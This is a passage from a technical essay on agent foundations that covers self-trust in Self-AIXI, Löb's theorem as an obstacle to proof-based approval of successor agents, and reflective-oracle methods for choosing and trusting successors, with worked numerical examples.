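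Wyeth's criticism is somewhat too strong, because the paper needs a real argument to get from the condition to a small shortfall. But the condition does rule out the swimmer's mistake by assumption, and that mistake can occur in an ordinary setting with two islands and some water.

Another theorem in the 2023 paper assumes more directly that the agent predicts it will do nearly as well as certain other policies, or better. These policies form a sequence that learns to do well in every environment in the class. The theorem concludes that Self-AIXI will also do well. The swimmer fails this condition too, because it predicts 0.5 for itself when a policy that jumps would get 1. Catt and colleagues say they have not yet found interesting classes that satisfy all the theorem's assumptions.

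Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, introduce an agent that learns the values of its actions without a model of the environment. They also report a proof that Self-AIXI eventually comes within ε of optimal performance, "without any ad-hoc assumptions". A result without such assumptions has to exclude the swimmer another way, for example by making the agent explore or by changing how it updates on its own action. The result would not repair Wyeth's theorem by itself, because self-reflective AIXI has a single set of beliefs about itself and the world, and it can disagree with Self-AIXI about actions they never take.

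### How an agent keeps or loses trust in itself

The theorem also required the agent's self-trust to last as it gained experience. Wyeth describes a basin of attraction for self-trust, a range of starting beliefs from which the agent's own history keeps its self-trust high. This part of the argument concerns only what actually happens, so the error about untaken actions doesn't affect it.

Suppose the agent starts with odds of a million to one that it follows its rule in the true environment. In a deterministic environment, this hypothesis predicts every percept with certainty, so no percept can lower the odds. If the rule always has a single best action, the agent's actions can't lower them either.

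Ties are the exception, because the oracle may randomise when two actions are equally good, and the agent's rule might then give each a probability of 1/2. A rival hypothesis that predicted the chosen action with certainty would double its odds relative to the rule each time. Ten correct predictions would cut the rule's lead from a million to one to about a thousand to one, and twenty would eliminate it. Wyeth's claim that the agent stays near-optimal forever therefore assumes no ties. It also assumes that rewards lose value at a constant rate, so that the number of steps that matter doesn't grow over time.

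But an agent that follows its rule is unlikely to lose much trust through ties. Ville's inequality, a standard result, implies that the evidence against a true hypothesis has at most a 1/K chance of ever reaching a factor of K. If the agent starts with odds of a million to one that it follows its rule, those odds therefore have at most a one in a thousand chance of ever falling to a thousand to one. The bound also holds when the environment includes chance events, which Wyeth excluded by making the environment deterministic.

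A fault is much stronger evidence. If the agent is sure that it follows its rule without exception, one action that the rule forbids refutes that hypothesis completely, however much weight it had. What happens next depends on the other hypotheses. Suppose an agent with two actions starts with these weights:

- 99% on following its rule without exception;
- 0.9% on following its rule with a fault in 1% of steps;
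- 0.1% on other hypotheses that give each action a probability of 1/2.

After one fault, the first hypothesis is ruled out and the second has only about 15% of the weight. Each later step in which the agent follows its rule nearly doubles the odds of the second hypothesis against the others, so its weight reaches about 99.4% after ten such steps. The agent then trusts itself almost as much as it did before the fault, but it also expects occasional faults. Wyeth counts this as an advantage over AIXI.

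The fault can even help the swimmer. Its leading hypothesis now gives an accidental jump a probability of 1%, so conditioning on a jump no longer rules out that hypothesis. If the other hypotheses again give it a 30% chance of swimming, jumping is worth about 0.83, and the swimmer jumps. A swimmer that has never had a fault can stay on its island forever and still trust itself, because staying is always consistent with the hypothesis that it follows its rule.

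A designer can put an agent in the basin only by raising the prior weight of one particular hypothesis. Wyeth finds this clumsy and would prefer to build in the knowledge as logical statements, perhaps using a method by Hutter and others for assigning probabilities to such statements. With weights alone, a designer can only make a belief more likely at the start, and later evidence can overturn it. Wyeth is not sure whether agents' beliefs should be this easy to overturn.

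## Trusting a successor without a proof

A successor is an agent that the present agent builds or turns itself into. Wyeth would like to express some of an agent's self-trust as logical statements instead of prior weights. Much of the early research on successors used only logic, and Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain why in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. If an AI system becomes superintelligent by modifying itself, the result depends on whether the original system reasoned correctly about its modifications. People already use formal methods where they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software.

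Under proof-based licensing, an agent may build a successor only after proving that the successor's actions will be acceptable. The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, follows a similar rule. It can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after an internal search finds a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) classifies this as a "proof-carrying gate".

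### How Löb's theorem blocks the proof

Suppose an agent proves things in a formal system T, such as Peano arithmetic, and considers a successor that takes an action only if T proves the action acceptable. The agent doesn't know which proofs the successor will find. To license it, the agent must therefore prove in T, for every action a, that

if T proves "a is acceptable", then a is acceptable.

The agent already acts on what T proves, but T would be inconsistent if it proved the line above for every action. By Löb's theorem (1955), whenever T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", T also proves φ. T would therefore prove every action acceptable, including actions that it can also prove disastrous.

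The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" but does not prove φ. Adding "φ is false" to T then gives a consistent system, T′. T′ proves that T does not prove φ, because otherwise φ would be true. But T does not prove φ exactly when T′ is consistent, so T′ proves its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

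Real programs can search only for proofs up to some length k, but a version of Löb's theorem covers this case. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states it for a formula φ that may mention k. Suppose the system proves, as a single statement about all large k, that φ is true if it has a proof no longer than k. Then φ has such a proof for every large enough k.

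The agent can still approve a successor that uses weaker reasoning. Let T₁ be Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can trust a successor that uses Peano arithmetic, but that successor can trust only agents weaker than itself. An agent that starts ten such levels above Peano arithmetic runs out of levels after ten generations.

An infinite series of systems would not run out, but if each system extends Peano arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then each also proves something false about the ordinary whole numbers. This follows from a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong, presented in *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013), that such systems have only nonstandard models.

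### A chain of agents that quit, continue or explode

LaVictoire's post *a simple model of the loebstacle* describes a chain of agents in which this obstacle has a measurable cost. Agent n has three options:

- quitting ends the chain and pays 0;
- exploding ends the chain and pays −10;
- continuing pays 2^−n and passes the choice to agent n + 1.

Each agent counts the payoffs from its own step onwards. If every agent continues, agent 0 gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2.

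Each agent goes through a list of pairs of an action and a utility, starting with the highest utility. It takes the action from the first pair for which Peano arithmetic proves that the action yields at least that utility.

Suppose the first pair on agent 1's list is exploding with a utility of 1. Agent 1 will explode only if Peano arithmetic proves that exploding yields at least 1. Exploding yields −10, so Peano arithmetic can prove this only if it is inconsistent, in which case it proves everything. Proving that agent 1 won't explode would therefore prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic itself can't do. So agent 0 can't rule out that continuing yields only 1 − 10 = −9. It can prove that quitting yields 0, so it quits, even though continuing would yield 2.

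The agents succeed with a different list. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves that the first pair on every agent n's list is continuing and a utility below 2^(1−n), the utility agent n would get if everyone continued. If Peano arithmetic proved that everyone continues, it would also prove that continuing yields at least the listed utility. Every agent's first search would then succeed, and everyone would continue. A proof that everyone continues would therefore make it true, so by Löb's theorem Peano arithmetic does prove it. LaVictoire calls the reasons for this success fragile, because the argument fails if any agent has to consider exploding before it reaches a correct pair for continuing.

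The straightforward form of proof-based licensing is therefore limited to weaker successors, but some modified rules avoid this limit. *Working through a small tiling result*, a forum post from May 2025, describes a program that must take some chocolate and accept only successors whose own chains of successors will always take it too. If the program accepts a successor only after proving this directly, it can't accept itself. To do so, it would have to prove that its proofs are right even about a program that refuses chocolate, and Löb's theorem would then produce a contradiction.

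The post changes what the program has to prove. A program now counts as good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is provably good in this same sense. To accept itself as a successor, the program has to prove that it accepts only programs it can prove good, which is trivial because that is its rule. However, the modified program still rejects a successor that accepts programs after proving only that a proof of their goodness exists.

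*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* describes another program that accepts itself; its condition is that a successor can't lose in fewer steps than the program itself. *Vingean Reflection*, a post about open problems in this area, lists two designs that avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the opposite failure of putting a task off forever. It says researchers are still dissatisfied with both designs but have not said clearly what more they want.

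### Comparing successors with one query

An agent with a reflective oracle can choose a successor without proving anything about it. Suppose it has two candidate programs, B₀ and B₁.

1. It writes two versions of its world program, W(0) and W(1). In the first it builds B₀, and in the second it builds B₁.
2. It forms the usual comparison machine E, with u(W(1)) and u(W(0)) as the two utilities.
3. It asks the oracle about (E, 1/2) and builds the candidate whose number comes back.

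If B₁ has an expected utility of 0.8 and B₀ has 0.6, E outputs 1 with probability 0.6, and the oracle must reply 1.

Fallenstein and colleagues state their theorem for an agent that chooses between actions and don't discuss successors. But building a program is an action, so the theorem applies directly to building a successor, provided that both versions of the world are certain to halt. A comment under *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* suggests reflective oracles as a possible solution to the problem of how agents can trust their successors, because of how the oracles handle self-reference.

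The successor can consult the same oracle as often as its parent does, so it need not be weaker. LaVictoire considers only proof-based agents, but oracle agents in LaVictoire's chain would all continue if the chain is modified slightly. The original chain never ends if every agent continues, so the modified one has a 10% chance of stopping after each continuation. The result then follows from the definition of a reflective oracle.

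No agent now explodes, because quitting always yields 10 more and the oracle must rank the two correctly. The next agent can always quit for 0, so its best choice is worth at least 0. Continuing at step n is therefore worth at least 2^−n, which is more than quitting yields. Agent 0's expected payoff is 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.82. If we rescale payoffs to run from 0 to 1, the machine that compares continuing with quitting outputs 1 with probability 0.58, and the one that compares exploding with quitting outputs 1 with probability 0.08.

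Agent 5 might quit if there were no chance of stopping. If every later agent would continue forever, the machine that compares continuing with quitting never halts, so the oracle may give either reply.

The oracle agent also avoids the problem that stopped the proof-based agent, because it acts on the oracle's reply without having to prove from its axioms that the oracle is right. Whoever describes the agent assumes that the oracle is reflective, and the existence theorem shows that such an oracle exists even for machines that consult it.

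*Escaping the Loebian Obstacle* takes a similar approach for agents that use logic. It argues that an agent must already believe, outside its formal system, that the system is sound, and that this belief extends to proofs by other agents. This justifies accepting a proof from a successor. But to reason formally with that belief, the agent needs a stronger system, and the same question arises about a successor that uses that system. A reflective oracle avoids this series of stronger systems because its answers already cover programs that rely on those answers.

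### Successors that defy the comparison

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) lists a second obstacle to self-improvement. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary modification of a program is an improvement. The oracle isn't an algorithm, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but someone could still design a successor to thwart the comparison between it and the original program.

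Suppose B₀ is worth 0.5. B₁ asks the oracle the same question as its parent and does the opposite of what would justify the reply. It performs badly, with a utility of 0, if the reply is to build B₁, and well, with a utility of 1, if the reply is to build B₀. If the oracle replies 1 with probability r, B₁ is worth 1 − r on average, so

P(E outputs 1) = (1 − r − 0.5 + 1) / 2 = (1.5 − r) / 2.

As with the contrary machine, the only consistent value is r = 1/2. The agent builds B₁ half the time, and B₁ is then worth as much as B₀, because its own call to the oracle is a separate draw. The comparison is correct, but the agent can't use it to predict which kind of behaviour it will get.

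The oracle agent also applies a looser standard than proof-based licensing. It builds the successor that is better on average, even if some of that successor's actions may be unacceptable. Suppose the present program is worth 0.5, and a successor has a 99% chance of being worth 0.9 and a 1% chance of causing a disaster worth 0. The successor's expected utility is 0.891, so the agent builds it.

An agent can use the oracle for a stricter test. Let H be a machine that simulates the world with the successor in it and outputs 1 if the successor ever does something unacceptable. The agent queries the oracle about (H, 1/1,000,000) and builds the successor only if the oracle returns 0. A 0 guarantees that the risk is at most one in a million, if the agent's model of the world is correct.

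The guarantee holds even if H follows an endless line of successors and never halts unless one of them misbehaves. The oracle may assign the probability that H never halts to output 1, but it can't lower the probability that H really outputs 1. So it might reject a harmless line of successors, but it will never pass one whose risk is above the threshold.

A commenter on *Working through a small tiling result* proposed a similar standard for proofs, in which each generation has a small chance of failing and those chances shrink fast enough to keep the total risk low. For example, if the first generation has a one in two million chance of failing, and each later generation has half the chance of the one before, the total risk stays below one in a million.

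### Leaving a button to the next agent

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that simple logical agents can fail in two opposite ways. They may be unable to justify even obviously safe rewrites, or they may put off an important task forever. The oracle removes the first problem but can leave the second.

In the standard example, an endless line of agents takes turns, and each may press a button or leave it to the next. An agent gets 1 if it or a later agent presses, and 0 otherwise. Suppose every agent presses unless it can prove that a later one will. If each trusts the next agent's proofs, each concludes that a later agent will press, so none of them presses.

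An oracle agent could compare pressing with waiting by running the rest of the line. Pressing gives 1 immediately. If no later agent presses, the run after waiting never ends, so the comparison machine never halts. The reflection conditions then allow the oracle to give any answer, so its answers may lead every agent to wait.

*reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes a version in which every machine halts. Machine Aᵢ determines whether agent i presses. Machine Bᵢ is supposed to output 1 if agent i or a later one presses. It uses the halving search to act with the same probability as "Aᵢ or Bᵢ₊₁ outputs 1", so it doesn't have to run the whole line. The agents follow the rule

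Aᵢ = 1 − O(Bᵢ₊₁, 1).

An agent must press if Bᵢ₊₁ outputs 1 with probability below 1, and may press or not if that probability is exactly 1. (The post prints the threshold as 0, but its explanation requires 1.)

Suppose some Bᵢ outputs 1 with probability below 1. Then Bᵢ₊₁ does too, because Bᵢ outputs 1 at least as often as Bᵢ₊₁. But then agent i must press, so Bᵢ outputs 1 with certainty, contradicting the assumption. Every B machine must therefore output 1 with certainty, so every agent is free to wait. The oracle's replies about the B machines are all true, because each machine does output 1. But each does so only because the next one does, and the outputs no longer depend on whether anyone presses the button. The false theorems in Yudkowsky's note are similar, since each system proves that someone will press, but no ordinary number gives the step at which it happens.

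One commenter objected that endless delay can't happen in real life. If the line has a last agent, that agent gets 1 for pressing the button and 0 for not pressing, so it must press. Earlier agents are indifferent because they get 1 either way, so the oracle may have them all wait, delaying the press until the final step.

Fallenstein suggested restricting agents to utility functions on which sufficiently late actions have little effect. The post doesn't work out an example, but a discount of 0.9 per step is enough. Suppose the world has a 10% chance of stopping each time an agent waits, and pays 0 if it stops before anyone presses. Pressing now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.9, so

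P(E outputs 1) ≥ (1 − 0.9 + 1) / 2 = 0.55.

The oracle's answers must make every agent press at once. A one-in-a-million chance of stopping would also work, because E would still output 1 with probability at least 0.5000005.

The world program has to include the chance of stopping. If it instead always ran until someone pressed, then multiplied the payoff by 0.9 for each step of delay, the expected payoffs would be the same. But the program would again run forever if no agent in the line ever pressed, and the oracle's answers may then lead every agent to wait.

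Discounting also changes what the agent values. In a reply under the post, Taylor asked whether a wonderful civilisation that died after some number of steps could be almost as good as one that lasted forever. A discount of 0.9 implies that it could, since everything after the fiftieth step has only about 0.5% of the total weight. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* accepts a similar limit, and proposes trusting a successor approximately over a bounded horizon instead of fully certifying it.

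### A causal agent that replaces its own decision rule

Suppose an engineer plans to make two copies of a causal agent and have them play each other in the prisoner's dilemma. The agent may first choose whether both copies will run its own program (candidate 1) or NicerBot (candidate 0). Two causal copies get −9 each, while two NicerBots get 0 each.

The agent chooses before it is copied, so its choice causes what both copies do, and a causal agent takes both effects into account. It compares −9 with 0, as the masked agent did, so E again outputs 1 with probability 1/11. The oracle must reply 0, and the agent chooses NicerBot. If the engineer had copied it a moment earlier, both copies would have defected. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* advised human designers not to write a causal agent for this game. The definitions of the oracle and the causal agent imply that the agent would reach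 the same conclusion about itself.

A program that always cooperates would do as well as NicerBot here, but NicerBot does better if the opponent might not be a copy. With a 10% chance that the opponent always defects, NicerBot with ε = 0.01 averages −0.901, the program that always cooperates averages −1, and the causal program averages −9.

A causal agent that is going to face Newcomb's problem would build a successor that takes one box from some predictors and both from others, depending on when they made their predictions. This successor is therefore not simply an evidential agent. If the predictor will examine the agent after it has changed its program, a successor that takes one box gets $1,000,000 and a successor that takes both gets $1,000, so the agent builds the first. If the predictor has already examined the agent, the contents of the closed box are fixed and taking both boxes adds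 $1,000, so the agent builds a successor that takes both.

The date matters less when both players can choose programs that read each other's code. Suppose two causal copies already exist, and each must send either an unconditional defector or a NicerBot to play for it. Against a defector, a defector gets −9 and a NicerBot gets −9.01. Against a NicerBot, a defector gets −8.9 and a NicerBot gets 0. Each copy does best by sending whatever the other sends, so "always send a NicerBot" and "always send a defector" are both consistent. A cooperative oracle should select the first, though it can't help when the copies play directly.

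A successor with a different decision rule may also make different choices about its own successors. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) raises this problem for AI systems that revise their own method of improvement. When the revised version selects later successors, guarantees about the earlier version have to be checked again. How such guarantees could last over long sequences of updates is an open question in the survey. If its world program is certain to halt, the oracle agent can include later generations in that program and compare whole lines of successors.

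### When the agent has never seen the successor at work

So far the agent has had a correct model of the world. A learning agent has to rely on its forecasts, even for actions it has never taken, such as building its first successor. The oracle correctly reports what the agent expects, but those expectations may be wrong, as the swimmer's were.

Suppose the agent's present program is worth 0.6 and a new one would really be worth 0.9. The agent gives probability 1/3 to hypotheses on which the new program is worth 0.9, and 2/3 to hypotheses on which it is worth only 0.15. It values the new program at

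(1/3) × 0.9 + (2/3) × 0.15 = 0.4,

so it keeps the old one. Nothing that happens afterwards need correct the estimate. Having the successor's source code helps only partly. The agent can ask the oracle what the program would do in any given situation, but not which situations the real world will produce.

A trial run could determine whether the agent builds the new program. If the program passes with probability 0.9 on the favourable hypotheses and 0.15 on the others, a pass raises its value to about 0.71, and the agent builds it. Before the trial, the agent expects a pass with probability 0.4. If it trusts itself to act on the result, it values having the trial at about 0.645 and would give up as much as 0.045 to run it. An agent that doubts its own later choices might not think the trial is worth running.

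Overvaluing a successor could be worse than undervaluing one. An agent that overvalues an ordinary action takes it, gets a worse result than it expected and learns from that. If it overvalues a successor and hands over control, the old agent may have no chance to correct the mistake.

Proof-based licensing would not prevent such errors if the agent's axioms about the world were wrong. But a proof can cover every world that fits the axioms, however unlikely, whereas the learning agent averages over its hypotheses. The stricter test with H has the same weakness in a learning agent, because a risk that the agent believes is one in a million may actually be much larger.

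### Trust in an agent too capable to predict

The main objection to the oracle's solution is that it avoids the difficult part of the problem. Yudkowsky's wiki article *Vingean reflection* uses the example of the chess program Deep Blue. Its programmers didn't know which moves it would make against Kasparov, but they trusted it because they understood how it searched for good moves. Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, is reasoning of this kind about a system whose exact outputs one can't predict.

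Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent can't check what a more intelligent successor would do in every situation, because it would then already know the successor's actions and the successor wouldn't be any smarter. The oracle agent's comparison, however, depends on the successor's actual behaviour. The agent can also ask the oracle for the probability of any particular action to any precision.

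The agent never needs to ask for those details, but this is a weak defence. The agent gets one bit about an average over everything the successor might do, and that bit is reliable only if the oracle takes the successor's detailed behaviour into account. Using an average in this way resembles a rule from *Vingean reflection* in the proof-based work, that an agent should refer to its successor's actions only inside quantifiers, as in "every action the successor takes is acceptable".

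A better reply is that the research on successors had combined two problems. An agent can't always predict a more capable agent, and a proof-based agent can't trust even an agent that reasons exactly as it does. Löb's theorem causes the second problem, and a reflective oracle removes it. Agents with the same oracle can predict one another, and a successor can still improve on the original agent by using a better decision rule, as NicerBot improves on the causal agent.

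This reply leaves the first problem unsolved. The oracle's guarantees cover only programs that use the same oracle, so a parent would have no reliable way to evaluate a successor that had a more powerful device.

Wyeth defends studying agents with unlimited computing power, arguing that some difficulties of being part of the world don't come from limits on computing, such as the chance that the environment corrupts the agent's program. But he acknowledges that every agent inside a computationally bounded universe is itself bounded, so the result might be a "theory of nothing". This worry is serious for successors, because a real agent would usually build one to get something that thinks better or faster than it does.

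Logical induction comes closer to what Vingean reflection requires. A logical inductor improves its probabilities as it computes for longer, so its later versions can work out things that its present version can't. A comment under *Working through a small tiling result* explains that it nevertheless learns to trust them. If it learns that its future self will give a statement probability 0.8, its own probability for that statement also tends towards 0.8, even if it doesn't know how its future self will reach that number. However, the trust holds only in the limit, and the commenter warns that the inductor may make any finite number of unfounded judgements before then. A reflective oracle gives correct answers from the first query, but only about programs that are no better at predicting than the agent itself.
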